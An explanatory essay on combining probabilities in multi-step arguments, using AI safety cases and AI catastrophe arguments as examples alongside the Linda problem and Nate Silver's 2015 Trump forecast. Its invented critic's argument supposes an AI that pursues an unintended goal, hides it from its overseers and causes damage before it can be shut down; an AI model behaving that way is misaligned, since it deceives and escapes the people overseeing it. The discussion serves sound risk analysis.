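# Multi-step arguments in AI safety cases and AI risk arguments, and how to check their probabilities

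## How the probabilities of joined claims and alternative routes combine

Arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) usually have several steps. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe rely on claims about what companies will build, how the systems will behave and whether anyone will be able to stop them. Developers who believe a particular system is safe rely on claims about its abilities, tests and safeguards. A reader can assign a probability to each claim, and the probability of the conclusion then depends on how the claims combine. The same rules of elementary probability theory apply to both kinds of argument.

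A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies for advanced AI.

Take an invented example. A company wants to release an AI system that writes and runs computer code for its customers. The company argues that the system will not cause a disaster:

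1. The company has listed every way in which the system could do serious harm.
2. Its tests measure the abilities that those harms would require.
3. The system showed its full ability in the tests.
4. The results fell below the level at which serious harm becomes possible.
5. Nothing that customers add after release will lift the system above that level.

A critic argues that it will cause one:

1. Customers will put the system in charge of important machines, such as those that run a power grid.
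2. The system will pursue a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. It will hide this from the people who watch it.
4. Those people will notice only after it controls many machines.
5. It will then do great damage before anyone can shut it down.

Both arguments are conjunctive, which means that each needs all of its claims to be true to reach its conclusion. In a disjunctive argument, the conclusion follows if any one of several claims or routes holds. The critic could make one by dropping the chain and listing separate dangers, any of which would be enough: thieves might steal the system, a customer might turn it against a rival, or a faulty update might switch off its limits. As the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, real disasters can mix the two forms, so that one happens if A and B are both true, or if C is.

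### The chain rule and the product rule

The joint probability of several claims is the probability that they are all true together. For three claims the chain rule gives it as:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities. P(B given A) is the probability of B if A is true. Counting outcomes shows why the rule works. If A holds in 900 of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, B in 80% of those 900, and C in half of the 720 where both hold, then all three hold in 360, or 36%.

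The rule is exact however the claims are related, provided that each probability after the first is conditional on all the claims before it. If a reader gives each of the five steps in the company's argument 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If a reader gives each of the five steps in the critic's argument 60%, again assuming the earlier ones, the probability is about 8%.

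People often judge the probability of each claim on its own and multiply the results, which is called the product rule. When the claims are judged separately like this, the rule is exact only if they are independent, meaning that learning that some are true does not change the probability of the others. The company's claims are probably not independent. A team that listed every serious harm is likely to be careful, and a careful team is more likely to have designed good tests, so step 2 is more probable if step 1 is true.

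Even with three claims, multiplying their separate probabilities can give a much lower result than the chain rule. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a technical report on safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.612. If the second claim has probability 0.89 given the first, and the third has probability 0.95 given the first two, the chain rule gives 0.761. The result is higher only because the claims are dependent, since their individual probabilities are unchanged.

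### Limits that hold under any dependence

Often nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, but their joint probability still has two limits. It cannot be higher than the probability of the least probable claim, and it cannot be lower than one minus the sum of the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is one minus its probability. If the doubts add up to more than one, the lower limit is zero. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived both limits in 1935. According to *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995), the philosopher Ernest Adams was the first to recognise how much the sum of doubts matters for reasoning from uncertain premises.

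Edgington explains the limits with a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long, and two broken matches are 0.9 and 0.8 units long. Laid end to end, the matches measure 1.7 units, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. They can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. The match lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true.

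If ten claims each have a probability of 95% and are independent, their joint probability is about 60%. Without the independence assumption, it can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. In a hundred equally likely scenarios, each claim is false in five. If no two claims are false in the same scenario, 50 scenarios contain a false claim, so the joint probability is 50%. If all ten claims are false in the same five scenarios, the joint probability is 95%.

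| Number of claims at 95% each | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The range widens quickly as claims are added. Wallmann and Kleiter study the same widening in several other forms of argument in *Degradation in Probability Logic*. When the doubts are small, the figure calculated by assuming independence is close to the bottom of the range. An assessor who multiplies ten claims at 95% and has overlooked a link between them may therefore be as much as 10 points too high or 35 points too low.

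Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that the worst case is logically possible whenever the conclusion depends on every premise. They treat independence as an inductive assumption, which needs support from evidence about the world. An assessor who multiplies the premises' probabilities in effect adds the claim that the premises are independent, and this may be the only claim in the argument that nobody has examined.

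### Alternative routes

For a disjunctive argument, it is easiest to calculate the probability that no route occurs and subtract it from one. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 10%, the probability that none occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one occurs is about 65%. Adding the ten probabilities would wrongly give 100%, because addition double-counts futures in which two routes occur.

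The probability that at least one route holds is no lower than that of the most probable route and no higher than the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. For the ten routes, each with a probability of 10%, it ranges from 10%, if they all occur in the same circumstances, to 100%, if no two can occur together. When claims tend to be true or false together, a conclusion that needs all of them is more probable than it would be if they were independent, and a conclusion that needs only one is less probable.

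The probability given to a route has to cover every step to the disaster. "Thieves might steal the system" is one event, and several more must follow before the theft leads to catastrophe. Most routes on a disjunctive list are chains like this, and writing each as a single line hides the multiplication inside its number. The essay *AI doom is not only disjunctive* combines the two forms, treating disaster from any one advanced AI project as conjunctive and fairly unlikely, and disaster from all such projects over time as disjunctive and more likely. To use invented numbers, if disaster from one project takes five steps at 40% each, its probability is about 1%, but the probability of at least one disaster across a hundred independent projects is about 64%. Real projects copy one another's methods, so their outcomes are not independent, and the figure for a hundred of them would probably be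 lower.

### The same facts as a case for safety or for danger

If safety requires every safeguard to hold, a single failure is enough to cause danger, so every conjunctive account of safety can be restated as a disjunctive account of danger with the same content. For example, if ten safeguards must all hold, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance of safety is about 60%. The same system can be described as having ten ways to fail, each with a 5% chance, which together give about a 40% chance of disaster. A company might prefer to describe the ten very reliable safeguards, and a critic the ten ways things could go wrong, even though they agree on the numbers.

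Engineers make the conversion routinely. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as an engine failure, and works back to the combinations of faults that would produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, describes how to transform a fault tree into its logical complement, a success tree, which shows the conditions that guarantee the event won't happen. The two trees contain equivalent information.

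The probability of disaster does depend on how the safeguards are arranged, which is a question of fact. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers who combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, to limit the harm when one fails. If any one layer is enough to prevent a disaster, then danger is the conjunctive conclusion, because every layer has to fail. If four independent safeguards each work 90% of the time, the chance of disaster is 34% when all four are necessary, and one in ten thousand when any one is enough. If instead all four always fail together because of a common cause (a single fact or event that makes several safeguards fail), the chance is 10% under either arrangement. That is a thousand times higher than the independent calculation gave for the layered design, but lower than the 34% it gave for the design that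 needs all four.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the layered picture to humanity's survival. They name four ways to survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that leave people unharmed, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so they multiply the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the failures before it, as the chain rule requires. The probability of doom is 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance of working, about 66% if every layer has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if every layer has a 90% chance.

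Cappelen and colleagues deliberately list ways of surviving so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only looking for a weak step in an argument for doom. This is a reasonable way to organise a debate, but the mathematics doesn't put the burden of proof on either side. Both sides have reason to check for omissions. Leaving out one of the conditions that must all hold makes a conclusion look more probable than it is, so a philosopher who forgets a way for humanity to survive overstates the probability of doom. Leaving out one of several alternatives makes the conclusion look less probable, so a company that forgets a way for its system to fail overstates the system's safety. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete and suggest a further entry for other survival stories, although they doubt that it would vindicate the strong optimist. The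 extra entry could still matter, since a fifth layer with an even chance of working would halve every one of their figures.

### Further commitments and further evidence

Whether lengthening an argument makes it less probable depends on what its author adds. For example, the company claims that the test results fell below the dangerous level, and it might add that they did so because the training data contained no examples of cyberattacks. If it asserts this explanation as well, the explanation must also be true, so the claim and the explanation together can be at most as probable as the claim alone. A reader who finds the fuller version more probable has committed the conjunction fallacy.

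The company might instead report that an outside laboratory ran different tests and got the same result. This is evidence that can make a claim already in the argument more probable. P(A and B) is never greater than P(A), but P(A given B) can be. The wording of a sentence does not always show whether it adds a claim or evidence. The explanation about training data, for example, would be evidence if the company had searched the data and found no attacks there. One test is to suppose that the added sentence is false and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

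In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor wants to know that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. Testing alone gives 95% confidence, and an automatic analysis of the program text gives 90%. If the two methods go wrong independently, the claim remains in doubt only where both have missed something, so the doubts multiply to 0.5% (5% × 10%) and confidence rises to 99.5%. Multiplying the confidences instead would wrongly give 85.5%, which is lower than either method gives alone.

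Extra premises can also be harmless when the conclusion does not need all of them. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say that they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" relies on all 1,000 answers, but "At least 600 are Democrats" is true even if as many as 29 of the 629 answers are false. Suppose that each answer has one chance in a thousand of being false. The chances of error across the 1,000 answers add up to 1, so the probability that all the answers are true could be as low as 0. The weaker conclusion is still at least 97.9% probable, however the errors depend on one another, because it can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are. A long argument can therefore be strong if its conclusion is modest and its support is partly redundant.

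### Why the premises give only a lower limit

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. Edgington proves this by noting that the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true, and may be true in others. In her example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, meets Bright hurrying away, and infers that the lecturer will be Dullard. If each premise is at least 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. The conclusion is false if either premise is false, unless the two lecture together. In another of Edgington's examples, the conclusion can more easily be true when a premise is false. If Mary is 90% likely to outscore John in a test, and John is 80% likely to outscore Sue, then Mary is at least 70% likely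 to outscore Sue. Mary could still outscore Sue if the second premise is false, because John might come last and Mary first.

The joint probability of the premises is thus a floor under the conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes as its probability in the "worst-case scenario". The full calculation adds the cases in which the argument breaks down but the conclusion is true for some other reason:

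P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion given that some premise is false)

If the company's argument and its critic's are both valid, their joint probabilities set limits on the probability of a disaster. The company's five claims had a joint probability of 59%, so a disaster is at most 41% probable. The probability may be lower, because a system can turn out harmless even though its makers' tests missed something. The critic's five claims had a joint probability of 8%, so a disaster is at least 8% probable. The probability may be higher, because a disaster could arrive by a route that the critic never mentioned. The two figures are compatible, and together they put the probability of a disaster between 8% and 41%.

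To narrow that range, the reader has to judge what happens when an argument fails. Suppose the reader thinks there is still a 70% chance of no disaster if at least one of the company's claims is false. The probability of no disaster is then 59% plus 70% of the remaining 41%, or about 88%. The probability of a disaster is therefore about 12%. About 8 points of that come from the critic's chain, and the other 4 come from routes outside it.

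## Why added detail persuades: the Linda problem and the forecasters of 1982

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported tests of the conjunction fallacy on more than 3,000 people. In the best-known problem, participants read about an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations.

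Participants then ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. Yet 89% of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked it higher. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory.

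Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the error harder to commit. When 142 students saw only the two critical statements, 85% still chose the longer one. Some might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" because it appeared next to "feminist bank teller". Another 119 students therefore rated each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way, and 82% rated the longer statement higher. The error rate fell to 57% when the shorter statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist, and to 56% when people chose which statement to bet on for $10. It fell below half only among 64 graduate students who used the rating scale and had taken several statistics courses. Of these, 36% still made the error.

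Knowing the subject did not prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists medical problems, including one about a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of such a clot and partial paralysis is very unusual, but most of the physicians ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, the error rate averaged 91%. The researchers had told the physicians that the patient could have several of the listed conditions, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question confirmed that they had understood this. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their errors on the same questionnaire, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

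### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probabilities of events in 1983. One group judged the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other judged the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though adding an event cannot make the probability higher.

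The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a dramatic rise in oil prices together with a 30% fall in American oil consumption (0.36%) than to the fall in consumption alone (0.22%). Students in British Columbia gave a probability of 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, but only 2.2% to a flood anywhere in North America that drowns that many.

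Each forecaster judged only one version, so no individual broke a rule of probability, but the two groups' estimates cannot both be right. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, using separate groups has an advantage, because forecasters who never saw the invasion mentioned could not have taken the first question to mean a break without an invasion. Yudkowsky then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

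### Resemblance, causes and evidence

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the answers about Linda to representativeness, the degree to which a case matches a typical example or a mental model. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people use this resemblance to judge probability. Average rankings of the eight statements by probability and by resemblance were almost identical (correlation 0.98). When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

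Adding an invasion of Poland persuades in a different way, by giving the diplomatic break a cause. To test this effect, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., so age could no longer help to explain the heart attack, and the error rate was 29%.

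By the chain rule, the probability of an invasion and a break is P(invasion) × P(break given invasion). Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find the second factor more natural to judge. That factor is much higher than the product, and it raises their estimate of the product. A reader who checks a long argument by asking whether each step would follow from the last may make the same mistake, because a series of steps can follow naturally from a very improbable first step.

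Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) proposed in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that people asked how probable a statement is instead report how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of all women are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers, while among women like Linda the figures are 1% and 0.8%. The description of Linda then halves the probability that she is a bank teller and doubles the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, though the second is still lower. On this account, people who prefer the longer statement have judged the support correctly, but their answer about probability is still a fallacy.

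Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) varied the probability of the added claim separately from how well the evidence supported it, and the results of four studies favoured this account. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025) object in *The Conjunction Fallacy* that the well-supported claims in those studies were also the most relevant to the conversation, and they find that relevance itself raises the error rate. More than one of these explanations could be right, since a detail that fits the evidence will often also be typical and relevant.

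### Disputes about the wording

Several critics think that participants understood the questions differently from how the psychologists intended them. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, add that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Linda's description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question about two nested groups, so participants look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

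To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Fifteen of the students made the error, and only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical. In a second study, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, so that her description had already served a purpose. This reduced the error rate from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

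Tversky and Kahneman had also found the error in a game that did not use the word "probable". Players chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR over RGRRR, although GRGRRR contains RGRRR and can never appear without it. The longer sequence has a larger share of green, which makes it look more typical of the die. Money seems to help only a little in general. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The Effect of Incentivization on the Conjunction Fallacy in Judgments*, combined results from 3,276 people and found a small positive effect (d = 0.19).

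The ambiguity of "probable" may excuse many of the participants, but it doesn't help someone who must act on the answer. If an official approves an AI system because its safety case sounds plausible, the chance of an accident is the same whichever meaning of "probable" the official had in mind.

Asking for numbers of people reduces the error much more. In another version of the health survey, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, the error rate was 25%. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, it was 11%. They think counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that the change in meaning matters more, because people hear "how many" as a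 mathematical question. They gave the Linda problem in this form to 20 students, and none made the error. Under either explanation, someone assessing a long argument would do better to count imagined cases, as in the chain-rule example, than to judge probabilities directly.

### The joint experiments and their replication

The error can return when people estimate numbers but see only one of the groups. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was responsible. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" has invited everyone in either group, so participants might take "bank tellers and feminists" to include all the feminists. Kahneman doubted this, and the two designed experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig proposed the awkward phrase "bank tellers and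 are feminists", which can only mean people who are both. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

Different participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to each group. *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

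| Experiment | Other groups to estimate | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Both concluded that people are more likely to make the error when they have other groups to compare. Kahneman thought people read the phrase more analytically when they consider one group alone. Hertwig noticed that the extra groups in the third experiment lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists", so the choice of extra groups could create or remove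 the effect.

Hertwig also distrusted comparisons between people who answer different questions. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed how such comparisons can mislead by having one group rate the size of 9 and another rate the size of 221 on a scale from "small" to "large". The number 9 came out larger, probably because people compared it with other small numbers and compared 221 with larger ones. The two groups of Istanbul forecasters may also have had different events in mind when they chose a point on their scale. But their scale listed percentages, which left less room for personal standards than a scale from "small" to "large" does.

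The replication went against Hertwig's explanation. Like the experiment that had favoured him, it had no extra groups, yet both wordings roughly doubled the estimate. But the effect was absent for a second character, James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans, and gave lower estimates, 15.2 and 15.6, for the two phrases describing Republican artists. The estimates for the two parts of the combination were closer together for James (36 artists and 18 Republicans) than for Linda (58 feminists and 10 bank tellers). Mellers and colleagues had already suspected that a small gap leaves less room for the error. If they are right, arguments will mislead most when they join a very believable claim to a doubtful one.

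One task uses poker chips and gives people the probabilities as numbers. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which two of the ten chips are blue. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from a bag with the same mix and the other from a bag in which eight of the ten chips are blue. The single player has a 20% chance of winning and the team has 16%, but in an earlier experiment 29% of adults picked the team. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability Errors in Adults' and Children's Decision-Making*, found that adults who made more errors with chips also tended to make more errors about descriptions of people. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not the errors about chips. This fits the view that wording and stereotypes explain part of the fallacy, and that some people also have trouble combining probabilities they already know.

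### Detail as a sign of a reliable source

There is also a case for preferring detail. People who witnessed an event can usually describe it more fully than people who are guessing, so detail may be a reason to trust a source. To see when this works, suppose that a company's spokesperson says an outside laboratory has approved an AI system, and that there is a 50% chance the spokesperson has read the laboratory's report. Spokespeople who have read it add details such as dates and methods 60% of the time, and everything they say is true. Those who have not read it add details 20% of the time. In their case, the approval is real 30% of the time, whether or not they add details. When they do add details, the approval and the details are all true 5% of the time.

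If the spokesperson gives details, the probability that they have read the report rises from 50% to 75%, and the whole detailed story is about 76% probable (75% + 25% × 5%). If the spokesperson gives no details, the probability that they have read the report falls to 33%, and the approval is only 53% probable. It is therefore rational to trust the whole of a detailed statement more than a bare one. This is consistent with the rules of probability because the two figures rest on different evidence. Once the listener has heard the details, the approval alone is 82.5% probable, still more than the 76% for the whole story.

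The benefit disappears if details are easy to invent. If spokespeople who have not read the report add details just as often as those who have, a reader can't use the details to tell them apart. The approval is then 65% probable with or without the details, and the whole detailed story is 52.5% probable. A reader should therefore trust an account more when it includes details that an uninformed author would struggle to produce, such as test results that others can check. Details about the future should add less confidence, since nobody has witnessed the events.

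This defence does not fit the Linda problem, because nobody reports that Linda is a feminist and the same person ranks both statements. It fits the Istanbul forecasters better, because the second group might have learned something useful from the mention of an invasion. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and professional forecasters would already have known that the Soviet Union might invade. If the reminder did improve the second group's estimates, the first group had given too little weight to an obvious possible cause of a diplomatic break.

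Tversky and Kahneman accept that people often have good reason to prefer informative statements to safe ones. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to be right. They doubt that this fully explains the fallacy, because people also make the error in bets and numerical estimates, where being informative has no benefit.

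### Misjudged chains and forgotten alternatives

People can overestimate a chain of events without rating it above one of its own links. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between gambles and found that their estimates for a compound event lean towards the probability of its components. They overestimate the chance that every one of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a survey first published in 1974, describes three of the bets:

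- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, which has a probability of 50%;
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, replacing it each time, which has a probability of 0.9^7, or about 48%;
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, again with replacement, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%.

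Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the one red in seven tries. They chose the less probable bet both times. According to Tversky and Kahneman, this happens because people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough away from it.

The same habit would mislead a reader about the ten necessary safeguards at 95% each, which together leave about a 40% chance of disaster. A reader who starts from 95% will overestimate the chance of safety, and a reader who hears about ten possible failures and starts from 5% will underestimate the chance of disaster. Either way, the system seems safer than it is. The same bias makes the critic's chain of five steps at 60% each seem more likely than it is, because a reader who starts from 60% will overestimate the 8% chance that all five hold.

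Bar-Hillel's participants knew how many draws there would be. Someone who judges the chance of an AI disaster has to think of the ways in which it could happen, and the description of the event affects how many come to mind. This is the subject of support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) present in *Support Theory*. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between the support for a hypothesis, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it, and the support for its alternative:

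judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Support attaches to a description, so two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts of it. Unpacking a hypothesis, which means listing the possibilities it includes, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Suppose "a disaster" has 2 units of support and "no disaster" has 8, so the judged probability of a disaster is 20%. If "a disaster caused by theft, misuse, a faulty update or anything else" has 4 units, the probability rises to 33%. If a company instead lists the ways things could go well, and this raises the support for "no disaster" to 12 units, the probability of a disaster falls to 14%.

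Neither list changes the event, so at least one of the three judgements must be wrong, but the theory does not determine which. People given the short description may overlook real dangers, much as they overlook branches missing from a fault tree. People given the long one may give every item too much weight, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found experts did when they judged political scenarios. Adding alternatives to a list can therefore make a judgement better or worse.

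One check is to estimate the probabilities of several routes to disaster separately, along with the probability of no disaster. If the routes exclude one another, these probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. If an assessor's total is 130%, at least one estimate is too high, even if each looked reasonable on its own. Tversky and Koehler found that separate estimates tend to add up to more than the estimate for the whole, and that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies.

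## Six hurdles for Donald Trump: when multiplying stages gives too low a number

Detailed stories tend to sound more probable than they are. Listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities can correct for this, but it can also make the estimate too low. In August 2015, in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it the following year.

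*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the error critics found in this forecast, lists Silver's six stages: the free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop Trump. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. The statistician Peter Bruce multiplies these chances in *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* (Scientific American, 2016) and gets 0.5^6 = 0.0156, or a little under 2%.

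By early January 2016, before anyone had voted, Silver had raised the figure to 12 or 13% (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). Even if Trump had already passed the first two stages by then, a 50% chance at each of the remaining four would have given only 6%, about half Silver's new figure.

In May, Silver wrote that FiveThirtyEight "didn't just get unlucky" and that its early forecasts had been overconfident. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. The early figures were educated guesses, and too few comparable candidates had run to justify such a low figure. Silver thought 10 to 12% would have been a fairer starting point. A standard formula gives a similar range. If a forecaster starts with no opinion about the success rate of such candidates, and n of them have run and lost, the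 next one's chance of winning is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six losses and 10% after eight.

Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, responded in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). He doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost, and thought the real mistake was to override polls that had favoured Trump for a long time.

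### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In March 2016, after Trump had passed the first four stages, Yudkowsky called Silver's forecast an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets too low a number. With two stages left at 50% each, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74%.

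Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that Silver had probably not judged the later stages on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early states is probably stronger than he looked the previous summer, so his chance of collecting enough delegates should be higher too. Silver seems to have expected the opposite. An earlier Business Insider article quotes a note he added in December 2015, in which he warned that "the most difficult hurdles" were still to come.

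Remembering to make this assumption may not be enough. Yudkowsky thinks that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. A forecaster in August could suppose that Trump had won New Hampshire and still picture him as the weak candidate he seemed to be then.

People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. The market price of 74% could have meant something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of surviving the convention. Anyone who had read about overconfidence would have thought those figures overconfident. But if an event with a 90% chance of happening is split into six equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 98%. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% for any stage will give the whole event at most 53%, and a sceptic can push the figure lower by adding stages. *Disjunctive arguments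 can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the same reluctance makes the total too high when an event can happen by any of several routes.

Finally, some of the stages may be unnecessary. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, object that a candidate can lose a stage and still be nominated, as Trump was after losing Iowa. They also suggest a check that anyone could have made in 2015. Seventeen candidates were running, and all of them faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, but it should be close to 100% because one of them was almost certain to win. Silver could reply that some hurdles were peculiar to Trump, but then some of the other candidates would need much higher chances, even though Trump was leading them in the polls.

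The comparison with the betting markets is weaker evidence against Silver's forecast than it seems, because by March traders knew how Trump had won and who had dropped out, which nobody could have known in August. Even if Silver had used 74% for the last two stages together and kept 50% for each of the first four, his forecast would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August and criticises only the figures for the last two stages.

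### A shared unknown

In August 2015 nobody knew whether Trump's support would last, and this one uncertainty affected all six stages. Suppose that the support has a 50% chance of lasting, and that Trump has a 90% chance of passing each stage if it lasts and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Within each case, the stages are independent.

Judged on its own, every stage has a 50% chance (half of 90% plus half of 10%), exactly as Silver said. But the probability of passing all six is:

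0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 0.27

This 27% is 17 times the 1.6% from multiplying six 50% chances. The chain rule also gives 27%, because each success makes it more likely that the support is real. After one success the probability of real support is 90%, and after two it is almost 99%.

| Stage | Chance of passing it, given the earlier successes | Chance of passing every stage so far | The same, if every stage is given 50% |
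|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 27% | 1.6% |

The example also shows that updating too little makes the final probability too low. Suppose a forecaster takes the earlier successes into account, but moves only halfway from 50% to the correct figure at each stage. They will give 66% for the second stage and about 70% for each later one. The product of all six stages is then 8%, less than a third of the right answer.

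Nearly all of the 27% comes from the case in which the support is real, so the result depends heavily on how likely that case is. A forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance of real support would give Trump about 5%. Getting Silver's 1.6% would require a chance of real support of about 3%. It would have been better to estimate that chance directly, and the polls Wang relied on were evidence about it.

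The steps in long arguments about AI also share unknowns, such as how careful the company's team is. In the critic's argument for disaster, several steps would become more likely if the AI system were much more capable than expected. Joe Carlsmith's critics have accused him of the same fallacy for multiplying the probabilities of six premises about power-seeking AI.

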